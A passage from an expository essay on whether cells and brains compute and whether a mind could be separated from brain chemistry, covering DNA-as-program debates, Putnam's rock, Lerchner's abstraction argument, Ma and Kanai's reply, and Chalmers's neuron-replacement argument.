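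This is good evidence for the software comparison, because a sequence stored in a computer turned cells of one species into cells of another. But the two species were closely related, and the team had mostly copied a natural genome. They acknowledged that there was no cell whose genes were all understood. A programmer can copy a program, and even fix a bug in it, without knowing how most of it works.

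Engineers can design smaller programs from scratch. *Genetic circuit design automation* (2016) describes Cello, software that lets a user specify a circuit in Verilog, a language for designing electronic chips. Cello works out which logic gates the circuit needs, chooses genetic parts for them, simulates the result and produces a DNA sequence. Its developers made 60 of these circuits and put them into *E. coli* without further adjustment. Forty-five gave the right output for every combination of inputs, and across all 60, 92 per cent of the outputs were correct.

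The largest circuits that worked had 10 regulators and 55 parts, which is tiny by electronic standards. The developers also had to insulate each gate from the surrounding DNA so that it would behave the same way in every circuit. Still, Cello shows that a living cell, which nobody designed, can run a program that people wrote for it.

AI models can now write whole genomes, though so far only for things simpler than a bacterium. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used them to design complete genomes for viruses that infect *E. coli*, and some of the viruses worked. A virus can't read its own genome, so these genomes also needed a living cell to run them.

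### A program that needs a particular computer

Noble thinks the idea of a genetic program is mistaken. He points out that nobody could predict an organism from its DNA sequence alone, because the genetic switches respond to the rest of the cell and to its surroundings. No computer could run the sequence to produce life, "other than life itself". Heart cells and bone cells have the same DNA but use it very differently. Noble therefore compares DNA to a database that the cell draws on when it needs particular proteins.

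Some of these objections apply to ordinary software too. A program on a disk does nothing without a computer, and the same program can do different things with different inputs. A heart cell and a bone cell could be running the same program from different starting states. Noble also objects that gene activity is random, but Agüera y Arcas replies that many ordinary algorithms use randomness, and that Turing wanted a random-number instruction in an early computer.

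Another version of the objection, which Peluffo attributes to the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller, is that we could just as well call the cell the program and the DNA its data. This is a fair point about the metaphor, but it doesn't rule out computation. In Turing's universal machine, the coded table is a program for one purpose and data for another.

Noble's best objection is that it may not be possible to separate the program from the computer. Almost every attempt to clone an animal by putting one species' nucleus into another's egg has failed to produce an adult. In the one exception he mentions, researchers put a carp nucleus into a goldfish egg, and the egg clearly affected the resulting fish. If each genome needs its own kind of cell, part of what we would call the program is in the cell. Noble argues that the idea of a genetic program is much less attractive if the program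 needs its own special computer.

The synthetic bacterium counts against the strongest form of this objection, because its genome worked in another species' cell. But bacteria are simpler than fish, and *M. capricolum* was a close relative. Cells can apparently run each other's genomes within narrow limits, but they are far from interchangeable in the way Turing's digital computers are.

Another difference is that cells rebuild the equipment that reads their DNA. The genome contains the sequences for the proteins in ribosomes and polymerases, but a cell needs working ribosomes and polymerases before it can make more, so every cell inherits some from its parent. Similarly, programmers often write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, in the same language it translates, and then need an older compiler to translate the first version. Unlike a cell, which makes its own physical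 parts, a compiler doesn't build the chip it runs on.

A cell doesn't make all of its parts from a DNA template. Noble notes that the fats in cell membranes have no such template, and that an egg passes on existing membranes along with its DNA. Mitchell and Cheney add that the genome only has to set up conditions in which processes such as protein folding and tissue stretching usually turn out well, without encoding the physics behind them.

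### What sort of code?

*Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences* (Keller, 2015) traces the problem to people using "code" in two senses. One is a cipher, like Morse code. The genetic code is a cipher because it relates triplets of bases to amino acids, and biologists have worked it out in full. The other is what the physicist Erwin Schrödinger called a "code-script" in 1944, something that determines an entire organism. He described it as the architect's plan and the builder's craft combined.

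A list of proteins doesn't explain how those proteins come to form a heart or a wing, so biologists' success with the cipher can be mistaken for an explanation of the organism. Agüera y Arcas's argument has the same gap, because it moves from the rule about CGA and arginine, which belongs to the cipher, to a conclusion about life as a whole.

Keller thinks many critics of the word "program" imagined a fixed sequence of events, like a concert programme. She thinks the idea might still be useful if a program is instead a set of if-then rules for responding to what happens. The *lac* operon fits this description well.

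Mitchell and Cheney propose a different kind of program. They compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, an artificial neural network that learns to compress its examples and reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses compresses each picture in a narrow middle layer that has room only for the general features of horses. The second half of the network, the decoder, turns the compressed version back into a picture. Some autoencoders can also produce new pictures of horses.

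In this comparison, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the narrow middle layer, and the growing embryo is the decoder. The genome is too small to specify the position of every cell in an animal, just as that layer is too small to store every pixel of an image. Many genes together make some developmental paths more likely than others, and no part of the genome is a picture of a leg.

This helps explain how breeders can change one trait without changing the others, even though most traits depend on many genetic variants and most variants affect many traits. Similarly, users of some AI models of faces can change a face's age without adding glasses, although no single number in the model stands for either. In both cases, the right combination of small changes can have one large effect while its other effects cancel out.

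Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge that the comparison has limits. An autoencoder's decoder is usually fixed after training, but an embryo keeps building new decoders. Each new type of cell has different proteins for reading the DNA and different chemical marks on it, so different genes become available. Mitchell and Cheney also leave open what corresponds to the network's middle layer. If the comparison is right, it is an argument against picturing the genome as a list of instructions that the cell follows one by one, but not against treating development as computation, because an autoencoder is itself software.

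The roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin have defended a broader idea of what a machine is. In 2021 they argued that critics who say living things aren't machines have twentieth-century machines in mind, with fixed parts and designers who understood how they worked. Engineers now make soft robots and use learning and simulated evolution to produce designs that nobody fully understands. A cell is much more like these newer machines than like a clock.

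They are right that a machine needn't be rigid, predictable or fully understood. But if "machine" covers anything with organised parts that do something useful, the fact that a cell is a machine is little evidence that it computes. The *lac* operon is better evidence, at least if a process can compute without a user to interpret its results.

### Genes don't think

Even if cells run their DNA as software, it doesn't follow that a mind runs on DNA. Nearly all the cells in a person's body, including liver cells and neurons, have the same genome, so a liver could think if running that genome were enough for thought.

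Mayr allowed for this difference in his 1961 comparison. He called DNA the program for an animal's "behavior computer" because it controls the development of the nervous system and other organs. The animal then behaves in ways its nervous system makes possible. Von Neumann made a related point in the discussion after his lecture, saying that a realistic theory of the brain needs a network of neurons that our genes could set up.

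In his 1979 interview, Jacob said that genes ensure that human parents have a human child and affect things like eye colour, but he denied that intellectual or mental qualities are programmed. He compared asking how much of a person's intellectual performance came from nature and how much from nurture to asking the same about Romeo's love for Juliet.

Genes are also too slow to carry out most thinking. At the rate Bennett gave for bacteria, about 30 bases a second, a cell needs more than half a minute to copy a 1,000-base gene into RNA, and must then make the protein. An electrical pulse in a neuron lasts about a thousandth of a second. People can recognise a friend's face in well under a second, so their neurons must do it with proteins they already have.

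Neurons aren't simply logic gates. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that they were, and von Neumann used their work as a guide to building electronic computers. Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* explains that neuroscientists soon found this model was wrong for brains. Electrical pulses are important signals, but so are chemicals that act on individual neurons or spread through the whole body.

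Genes can still affect an animal's behavior long after they help build its brain. Noble describes research on rats whose mothers groomed them a lot when they were young. The grooming changed chemical marks on the DNA in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and made the rats more likely to groom their own offspring. This experience changed how the rats' cells used their DNA without changing its sequence.

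## What makes a physical process a computation if nobody built it to compute?

The *lac* switch in *E. coli* turns genes on and off in the pattern of a logic gate, and nobody designed it. Whether it computes depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. If the system only has to match a table of states, the switch computes, but so does almost everything else. If somebody has to design the system or read its results, the switch doesn't compute until a biologist reads them.

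### A rock that follows the table

Suppose a rock lies in the morning sun and warms by a tenth of a degree every second. Over the same six seconds, Turing's wheel clicks round with its lever free:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Rock | 10.0° | 10.1° | 10.2° | 10.3° | 10.4° | 10.5° |

We can say that the rock is "in q1" whenever it is at 10.0 or 10.3 degrees, "in q2" at 10.1 or 10.4, and "in q3" at 10.2 or 10.5. With these labels, the rock goes from q1 to q2 to q3 and back to q1, just as the wheel does. On the simplest account of implementation, which *Physical Computing* (2022) calls the simple mapping account, this is enough for the rock to implement the same computation as the wheel over these six seconds.

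The trick works because a steadily warming rock never returns to an earlier temperature. Every second the rock is in a new, unlabeled state, and we can give that state whichever label the wheel's table requires. With a longer list of labels, the same rock could run a chess program. But somebody has to work out the wheel's positions, or the chess moves, before writing the list, and the rock only marks the passage of time.

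Hilary Putnam turned this trick into a theorem in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. According to the theorem, every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. Putnam used the system's entire physical state instead of its temperature, and assumed that outside influences keep that state from ever repeating exactly.

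A computation with inputs and outputs is harder to attribute to a rock, because a rock doesn't produce outputs such as lighting a lamp. Putnam, who had done more than almost anyone to popularise functionalism in the 1960s, concluded that in these cases anything with the right outward behaviour also implements any inner organisation that would produce it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes his conclusion that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviourism", the view that having a mind is just a matter of behaving in certain ways.

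In 1990, John Searle wrote that on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He held that observers assign the 0s and 1s, which are no more part of a computer's physics than of the wall's. On his view, then, nobody could discover that the brain is a computer in the way that anatomists discovered it is made of cells.

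Mark Bishop uses the rock to argue against computational functionalism. If running the right computation is enough for consciousness, and rocks, clouds and rivers run every computation, then they are all conscious. Anyone who finds this absurd can give up computational functionalism, as Bishop does, or deny that the rock computes.

### Inputs that never came

One difference between the wheel and the rock is that the wheel would have done something else if the operator had pulled the lever. The table has six entries for the wheel's next position, and the six-second run used only three of them. If we treat a passing cloud as the rock's lever, the rock might cool from 10.2 degrees to 10.1. Under our labels, that is a move from q3 to q2, which Turing's table does not contain.

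Many philosophers therefore require the mapping to hold for every state and input in the table, including those that never occurred. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 1996 that this requirement is still too easy to meet. In a simplified version of his example, a strip of paper records the lever's setting at each tick and does nothing else. After "free, stop, free", we label the strip q3, because the wheel would have moved twice from q1. After "free, free, free", we label it q1. Leaving the lamp aside, every possible series of settings has a correct label, so the mapping holds even for inputs that never occurred. But whoever labels the strip has to count the "free" entries and work out where the wheel would be.

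Chalmers's remedy was the combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of values and each value must belong to a separate part of the physical system. A system that implements a three-digit binary counter, for example, needs a separate region for each digit. When the counter goes from 011 to 100, the left-hand region's next state must depend on the present states of the other two. The paper strip has no region for the left-hand digit, so it doesn't implement the counter.

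The requirement also becomes much stricter as machines grow. Each extra binary part doubles the number of states, so a machine with 20 parts has more than a million, and the physical system would have to continue correctly from any of them. A rock has plenty of atoms, but we have no reason to think they affect one another in the pattern of a chess program. Chalmers accepted that rocks implement some very simple tables, but this is a problem for functionalists only if rocks also implement the complicated ones that minds might need.

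### AND or OR?

Even when a system clearly follows a table, people can disagree about what it is computing. Bishop and Nasuto give the example of a logic gate whose output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading 5 volts as "true" | Reading 0 volts as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
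| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

On the first reading the device is an AND gate, and on the second it is an OR gate. Unlike with the rock, nobody has to know the answers in advance, and both readings hold for all four combinations of inputs. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that larger systems allow fewer consistent readings, but there is always a choice about which voltage counts as true.

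The *lac* switch is ambiguous in the same way. The genes are on if glucose is absent and lactose is present, which sounds like AND. But we can describe the same behavior by saying that the genes are off if glucose is present or lactose is absent, which sounds like OR.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a mind depends on whether its gates are AND or OR, but much less of one for someone who thinks it depends on which parts affect which others, because that pattern is the same on either reading.

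### A job without a designer

In Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a physical system computes only if it has the function, or purpose, of processing certain states, such as strings of digits, according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. On this account, a rock doesn't compute because it has no such function, even if somebody labels its temperatures to match the steps of a computation.

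*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) explains how Piccinini deals with arbitrary labels. Engineers can choose whether to call a voltage "0" or "1", but the circuit determines which voltages count as the same digit. If every later part of the circuit reacts to 4.9 volts in the same way as to 5 volts, the two count as the same digit.

A function doesn't need a designer. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, and evolution could give other organs the function of computing. The hypothetical pond protein from earlier has the function of counting food pulses if bacteria with the protein did better because its glow made them divide after every third pulse. If its cycle through three shapes is a useless by-product of its structure, the protein changes shape regularly but doesn't compute.

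Bishop and Nasuto reply that natural selection favours useful mechanisms without attaching a computational description to them. A bacterium that makes its enzyme at the right time survives equally well whether we call its switch AND or OR. They are right that selection doesn't determine which name we use, but it did affect which sugar levels trigger the switch, so the grouping of physical states has a basis in the bacterium's history.

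It is harder to show that a cell's function depends on differences between signals rather than on particular chemicals. Lactose is food as well as a signal, and a switch that responded to some other sugar would not help the cell digest it. The switch's response to glucose fits Piccinini's account better, because glucose affects the *lac* genes partly through a separate signal molecule, cyclic AMP, and another molecule could presumably have done that job.

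Some philosophers doubt that the brain computes at all. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, which shares an author with *The Idealized Mind* (2025), defends using computational models to study nervous systems but rejects the inference that those systems literally compute.

### Someone to use the answer

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues take another approach in *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), arguing that a physical system computes only when something uses it to compute. Without a user, the same system going through the same changes is just "going about its business". The user must be physical and able to put data into the system and read the result. Whether such a user is present is an objective fact, so a rock doesn't become a computer just because someone calls it one.

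*Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) defines physical computing as using a device to predict the result of an abstract process. Its example is the binary sum 01 + 10. A person encodes the two numbers in a device, lets the device change according to physical laws, and decodes its final state as 11. If she already knew that one and two make three, she has learned only that the device got this sum right. Once she has good reason to trust the theory of how the device works, she can use it for sums she hasn't done herself.

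*Physical Computing* warns that the theory may have the same problem as Putnam's mapping, because both rely on matching physical changes to abstract ones. But a user has to settle on her code before the device runs, whereas the rock's labels were assigned after somebody had worked out the wheel's positions. Someone could use a steadily warming rock as a clock by reading the number of seconds from its temperature. That would be a very small computation, and it wouldn't mean that the rock also computes chess moves.

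The user doesn't have to be human or have a brain. In 2017 Horsman, Kendon and colleagues applied the theory to living things and argued that bacteria can represent information in arbitrary signal molecules, for example to improve their food supply. In that case a cell is both the computer and its user. The pond protein wouldn't compute by itself, but it could be part of a computation if the rest of the bacterium responded to its glow as a sign that three pulses of food had arrived.

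Horsman and colleagues' account leads to much the same conclusion about cells as Piccinini's, and neither requires anyone to have built the mechanism. But Piccinini looks at what the mechanism is for, while Horsman and colleagues look at whether something is using it to represent something else.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the user's role much more demanding. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation requires a user who is already conscious. He published the paper in March as his own view, not his employer's, and it had 28,304 downloads within six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). The argument has five steps:

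1. At the scale of cells and chips, physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously. (Lerchner grants that physics may be discrete at the very smallest scales.)
2. A device may settle at certain stable voltages, but this doesn't make them symbols. Someone has to decide that a whole range of voltages counts as a "1".
3. That person, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker, links the symbols to concepts she already has, such as the concept of red.
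4. She can have the concept of red only because she has experienced red things and picked out what they have in common.
5. Computation therefore presupposes a conscious mapmaker, so it can't be what produces consciousness.

Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One person could read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock prices. Nothing about the voltages makes one reading correct. Treating such a reading as part of the physical process is a mistake Lerchner calls the "abstraction fallacy".

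Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but says this would be because of its physical make-up and never because of its program.

Lerchner also answers objections in advance. One is that some software sorts pictures by colour without being told what red is, so it seems to form concepts without experience. He replies that the software has found only a statistical average, which isn't a concept until someone who has experienced red connects it to that experience. Another objection is that neural networks escape the argument because they work with continuous quantities. He replies that digital computers store those quantities as strings of discrete symbols, and that even with an analogue chip, someone must decide which pattern of charge counts as the output.

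Others compare consciousness to wetness, which no single water molecule has. Lerchner thinks this comparison fails because wetness results from what the molecules physically do to one another, whereas a computation is only a description of what a machine does. Lerchner also thinks that putting the computer in a robot doesn't solve the problem. A camera produces voltages, and a converter turns them into numbers on a scale that engineers have chosen, so the program still works only with symbols.

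### Does the argument work?

The second step does not distinguish between naming the states of a chip and deciding which voltages belong to the same state. Lerchner says that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts makes no difference to a computation because the mapmaker has declared the two voltages identical. In a working chip, it makes no difference because the next transistor responds to both in the same way, and it would do so even if nobody understood the chip. Lerchner calls this mere physical settling. But if physical settling already groups the voltages, the mapmaker adds only the names, and a functionalist has no reason to think that consciousness depends on names.

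The fourth step has a different problem, because Lerchner uses "concept" to mean something only a conscious being can have. Functionalists think the right processing produces experience and concepts together, so they have no reason to accept this premise. Seraphina Astra has accused Lerchner of circular reasoning. Bishop and Nasuto say that functionalists are the ones arguing in a circle, because they count a machine as conscious only by assuming that the right computation is enough. That may be fair, but it doesn't support Lerchner's premise.

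Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a symbol has no physical effect. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything feels pain. But a neuron also fires when a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner would answer that in a living brain the experience is itself part of the physical process. He may be right, but someone could say the same of a suitably organised chip.

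Even if all five steps were sound, they wouldn't show that a computer can't be conscious, because a computer is a physical object as well as something we describe. Lerchner says that if a robot's chip were conscious, it would be conscious whatever algorithm it ran. This doesn't follow, because a chip running a different program goes through different physical changes, and some of these might matter to whether it is conscious.

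Bishop and Nasuto report a related point that the philosopher Ron Chrisley makes with racing cars. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, since the driver also needs skill, a good pit crew and so on. But when a team does win with a McLaren, the car is an essential part of its win. Similarly, computation might be essential to what makes some systems conscious without being enough by itself. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes would fully account for the consciousness, and that "computation" would just be our word for some of them. A functionalist could accept that, as long as the word refers to processes with the right organisation.

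### What is left without the labels

Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai published their reply to Lerchner in June 2026. They agree that symbols depend on whoever assigns them, and that any theory basing consciousness on those symbols fails. They instead defend intrinsic computational functionalism, the theory that consciousness, if it is computational at all, depends on organisation that a system has regardless of how anyone describes it.

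Ma and Kanai propose two tests to separate this kind of organisation from mere labelling. One is to rename the system's variables and see what stays the same. If we draw a triangle on graph paper and swap the names of the axes, its angles don't change, so the angles belong to the triangle. A gate's identity as an AND gate fails this test, because renaming the voltages turns AND into OR. The pattern of a high output only when both inputs are high passes the test if we apply the new names consistently.

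The other test is to interfere with the system. Its variables must affect one another, and changing one of them must change what the others do next in a characteristic way. Ma and Kanai apply the tests to several simple systems:

| System | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bimetallic strip, two bonded metals that bend when heated | It bends reliably whatever we call its states, but it has only one variable | Fails, because no variables affect one another |
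| Lookup table, a stored list of answers | It can copy another system's outputs, but changing its inner states doesn't have the same effects | Fails |
| Hopfield network, a small network that restores damaged patterns | After a small disturbance the other nodes correct the error; after a large one the network settles into another pattern | Passes |

Nobody thinks that a small Hopfield network is conscious, and Ma and Kanai present the tests only as minimum requirements. Turing's wheel would probably fail them, because the lever affects the wheel and the wheel affects the lamp, but nothing acts in the other direction. The wheel could still compute, because the tests concern which kinds of organisation could matter to consciousness, and plenty of computing systems may lack them.

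Ma and Kanai think Lerchner treats three different choices as if they were all labelling. A researcher chooses names for a system's states. She also chooses what to measure and where the system ends, for example whether to study single neurons or whole brain areas. Finally, she chooses a level of detail, which she can do by calculating where interfering with the system gives the most information about what happens next. The last two choices can be wrong, but names can't, so no experiment could refute someone who interprets Lerchner's voltages as stock prices. But an experiment could easily refute the claim that one group of neurons controls another, because stimulating the first group might have no effect.

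That is a convincing answer to the melody example. But Ma and Kanai concede that nothing inside a system selects its boundary or the variables to measure, so its structure is independent of the observer only once a researcher has made those choices well. Different measures can also favour different levels of detail in the same system. Two researchers could therefore agree on both tests and still disagree about which structure in a brain matters.

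Bishop and Nasuto object that "the right organisation" is an abstract category, so someone must decide which systems belong to it. This objection would apply equally to their own view that consciousness depends on metabolism. Metabolism is also a category, but bacteria had it before there were biologists to classify them. Their other objection is that a machine could share a brain's organisation and still have nothing at stake, because it isn't alive. That objection doesn't depend on whether computation needs an observer.

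### Parts that hold together

In *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness*, Derek Shiller considers what can count as a part of a system. He argues that anything that plays a role in a functional organisation must be cohesive, and that this is plausible independently of the rock example. The rock's "q1" was an odd state, since 10.0 and 10.3 degrees were united only by our wish to list them together.

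Such a rule could also exclude computers. Suppose a data centre simulates a brain neuron by neuron. Each simulated neuron is a set of numbers, which the system may move from one memory chip to another, and the circuits that update one neuron's numbers also update many others'. In a brain, each neuron is a single cell that does its own work throughout. If a part has to be one lasting thing with its own causes and effects, the simulated neuron may not qualify. Shiller concludes that several plausible limits of this kind would prevent digital systems built with current techniques from being conscious, even if they had the same functional organisation as a human brain.

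This is awkward for functionalists, who need some limit on what counts as a part to exclude the rock. They could choose a looser limit. The numbers in the data centre affect one another in the right pattern, and would have done so if the inputs had been different, so they meet Chalmers's requirements while the rock doesn't. Engineers could also build hardware with a separate physical unit for each neuron, which might satisfy a stricter limit.

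### A cell, a brain and a chip

The accounts disagree most about how much computing there is in the world, and about whether any of it could matter to consciousness:

| Account | The *lac* switch in a cell | A brain | A chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Computes, as a rock does | Computes, as a rock does | Computes, as a rock does |
| Chalmers | Implements a simple table | Implements very complex ones | Implements the programs it runs |
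| Piccinini | Computes if evolution gave it the function of processing signals | Computes if evolution gave it that function | Computes, because designers gave it that function |
| Horsman and colleagues | Computes if the cell uses it to represent something | Computes when it represents things for its own use | Computes while something uses it |
| Searle and Lerchner | Computes only under someone's description | Is conscious, but not because it computes | Computes only under someone's description |
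| Ma and Kanai | Has observer-independent organisation if its parts affect one another | Can have the kind of organisation that might matter | Depends on the organisation of the running system |
| Shiller | Needs cohesive parts to play each role | Has cells that could play those roles | May lack suitable parts with current techniques |

None of these accounts uses manufacture to decide whether a process is a computation. Piccinini allows a system's function to have evolved, and Horsman and colleagues allow the same of its user. Searle and Lerchner deny that either a cell or a chip computes by itself. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* defines a computer as a "usually highly-engineered" device, which allows for one that nobody engineered.

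## Can what a brain computes be separated from the brain's chemistry?

A program can move to a new computer because it doesn't depend on most of what happens inside the old one. If a mind is a program, we should be able to move it too, perhaps from neurons to silicon, and leave the brain's chemistry behind. Nobody knows how to do this with a person, so philosophers have imagined doing it one cell at a time.

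### One neuron at a time

In 1985 Tom Cuda argued that a person whose neurons were gradually replaced with silicon chips would stay conscious. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, developed the argument in detail. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A chip can do everything a neuron does for its neighbours, giving the same outputs for the same inputs.
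2. A brain with such chips in place of some or all of its neurons therefore keeps its organisation, and the person behaves as before.
3. If the all-silicon brain had no experiences, they must either have stopped at a single replacement or faded over many.
4. It is implausible that swapping one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience.
5. It is also implausible that experience could fade while a rational person went on believing it was vivid.
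6. So the all-silicon brain probably has experiences too.

Chalmers defended the fifth step by describing a man called Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe remarks on the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache. If his experience has been fading, he sees pale pink and feels only a twinge, so he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, although he reasons as well as ever. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but the damage has affected how they form beliefs, and nothing like that has happened to Joe.

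John Searle suggested in 1992 that the patient might notice himself going blind as chips replaced his neurons. He might want to cry out, but hear his own voice calmly report that he saw a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to this horror, because the remaining neurons would behave as they would have anyway and the chips would do what the replaced neurons would have done.

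The fading qualia argument doesn't rule out a silicon brain that sees blue where the original saw red. For this case, Chalmers divided the replacement into ten stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change the experience noticeably. Suppose we build the silicon circuit for that stage and install it in a woman's head beside the neurons it copies, with a switch between them. She looks at an apple while we flip the switch back and forth. Her experience "dances" between two colours, but she notices nothing, because the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He admitted that the argument leaves a few gaps, such as colour differences too slight to notice.

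Chalmers concluded that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. By functional organisation he meant the way a system's parts affect one another, as in his combinatorial-state automata, described in enough detail to determine everything the system would do. He was willing to replace the chips with tiny people, and then with a single worker, much like Turing's clerk, who keeps a written record of every neuron's state. He thought the whole arrangement would have experiences, though the worker wouldn't share them.

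### What a neuron does besides firing

The chip in the first step would be fairly simple if neurons only exchanged electrical pulses, or spikes. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that neurons do much more, and that evolution has thoroughly mixed the brain's information processing with its metabolism (the chemistry that keeps its cells alive).

One of her examples is nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal. Most chemical signals cross from one neuron to the next at a particular junction, but nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and spreads in all directions. A chip replacing a neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. If the neighbouring neurons were also replaced with chips, the real substance would no longer be needed, but something would still have to calculate where it would have spread.

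Spikes may do more than carry signals. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels which found that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of reactive oxygen species, damaging by-products of its metabolism. A chip that replaced the neuron wouldn't produce these by-products, so it would have to simulate the neuron's metabolism to fire when the neuron would have.

Pober and Schwitzgebel add other complications. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Blood flow affects neurons, as do the glial cells that surround and support them. Many changes inside a neuron build up over time without immediately causing a spike. Cao suggests counting these changes among the neuron's outputs because they affect its later responses. She also points out that simulating just two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of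 computation.

Electric fields are harder to assign to any single neuron. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, emphasises the large-scale rhythms seen as brain waves, which depend partly on ion movements too weak to trigger a spike. He describes an experiment in which researchers showed flies two objects flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend more to the larger object. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains, linking the smaller object with reward. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronised with its flicker.

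Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on combining these diffuse rhythms with signals between particular cells. The experiment is good evidence that the rhythms are related to attention, but a fly could perhaps attend to things without feeling anything. Ned Block has also objected that if the rhythms mattered so much, flickering electric lights ought to have obvious effects on our experience, and Godfrey-Smith concedes that this is a good point.

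The biology makes it unlikely that anything much simpler than a neuron could replace one. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree, even though they believe that consciousness can occur in very different materials. They think that matching a neuron precisely enough to replace it would probably take another biological neuron.

Chalmers replies that if no chip can do a neuron's job, then no silicon brain has the same organisation as a human one, so his principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent even with consciousness being impossible without neurons and glia. Chalmers's answer saves the principle, but it means we can't use the principle alone to determine whether a mind could exist without the brain's chemistry.

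### How exact must the copy be?

Functionalists can reply that a copy needs only the details that matter. A prosthetic neuron, for example, would not have to weigh the same as the original.

Godfrey-Smith objects that "doing the same thing" comes in degrees. A chip that responds a millisecond late does almost what the neuron did. As more neurons are replaced, the differences add up, both inside the brain and in the person's behaviour. The replacement argument requires the brain's organisation to stay the same throughout, and if it changes a little at each stage, experience might change with it.

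Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a neuron given the same input twice may respond slightly differently. A chip whose response falls within that range of variation is as accurate as the neuron itself can reliably be. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) makes the same point with digital music. Converting a sound wave into numbers introduces small errors, but these don't matter if they are smaller than the variation in the original equipment.

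Keeping a chip's timing error within a neuron's normal variation works for a single response, but not automatically for a long series. Suppose a signal passes through 100 neurons, each typically a millisecond early or late at random. The errors partly cancel, so the signal typically arrives about 10 milliseconds off. Now suppose the signal passes through 100 chips, each half a millisecond late every time. Each chip's error is smaller than a neuron's typical error, but the signal arrives 50 milliseconds late. Godfrey-Smith adds that neurons change through use, so an early difference can also affect how they respond later. A digital recording doesn't have this problem, because playing it doesn't change how it plays the next time.

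So the chips would have to reproduce the neurons' average behaviour, the size and pattern of their random variation, and how these change with experience. Engineers could get closer to this by refining a simulation.

A digital computer can't copy a brain exactly, because voltages and concentrations vary continuously and it can only approximate them. An exact copy would also need to undergo the same random disturbances at the same moments as the original. But a person's own brain would fail that test if we could run the same afternoon twice, and nobody would conclude that she was unconscious the second time. It is more reasonable to require a copy close enough to preserve her experience. We can't say how close that is without knowing which details experience depends on, and the two sides disagree about which details those are.

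Adding detail also creates a problem for functionalists, because fewer materials can have the organisation that matters if it includes glia, nitric oxide and the chemistry inside each cell. Cao, a functionalist, accepts this result. She thinks that what a brain does determines its mental states, but that very few things other than brains could do it.

### Would she notice the switch?

According to Seth, Block thinks the replacement argument begs the question even if perfect chips are possible. If consciousness depends on the brain's material, replacing that material would change the person's experience. She might still report no change, because people don't always notice when their experience changes.

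Block is right that her reports would be worthless as evidence. The chips send the same signals to her mouth as the neurons did, so she would report an unchanging red apple whether or not her experience had changed. Chalmers predicted this report and thought it would be hard to dispute seriously. But the report can't decide between the two theories, because both predict it.

But Chalmers's argument depends on both what she would say and how strange it would be for a rational, attentive person to be so wrong about her own experience. Anyone who thinks the material matters has to accept that this could happen. Chalmers added that the molecules in our neurons change all the time. If such details affected experience, the colours we see might be changing back and forth now without our noticing. One could answer that replacing a protein molecule with another of the same kind is a much smaller change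 than replacing a cell with a chip, but it would be hard to say where the harmless changes stop.

So if the chips are perfect, anyone who denies that the silicon brain is conscious must suppose that the woman is wrong about her own experience. If they aren't, her behaviour may change along with her experience, and she needn't be wrong about anything. The biological objection is therefore more damaging than Block's.

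### Computations that die with their hardware

Even nonliving hardware can be hard to replace. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, proposed mortal computation, which "dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because another machine can run a copy.

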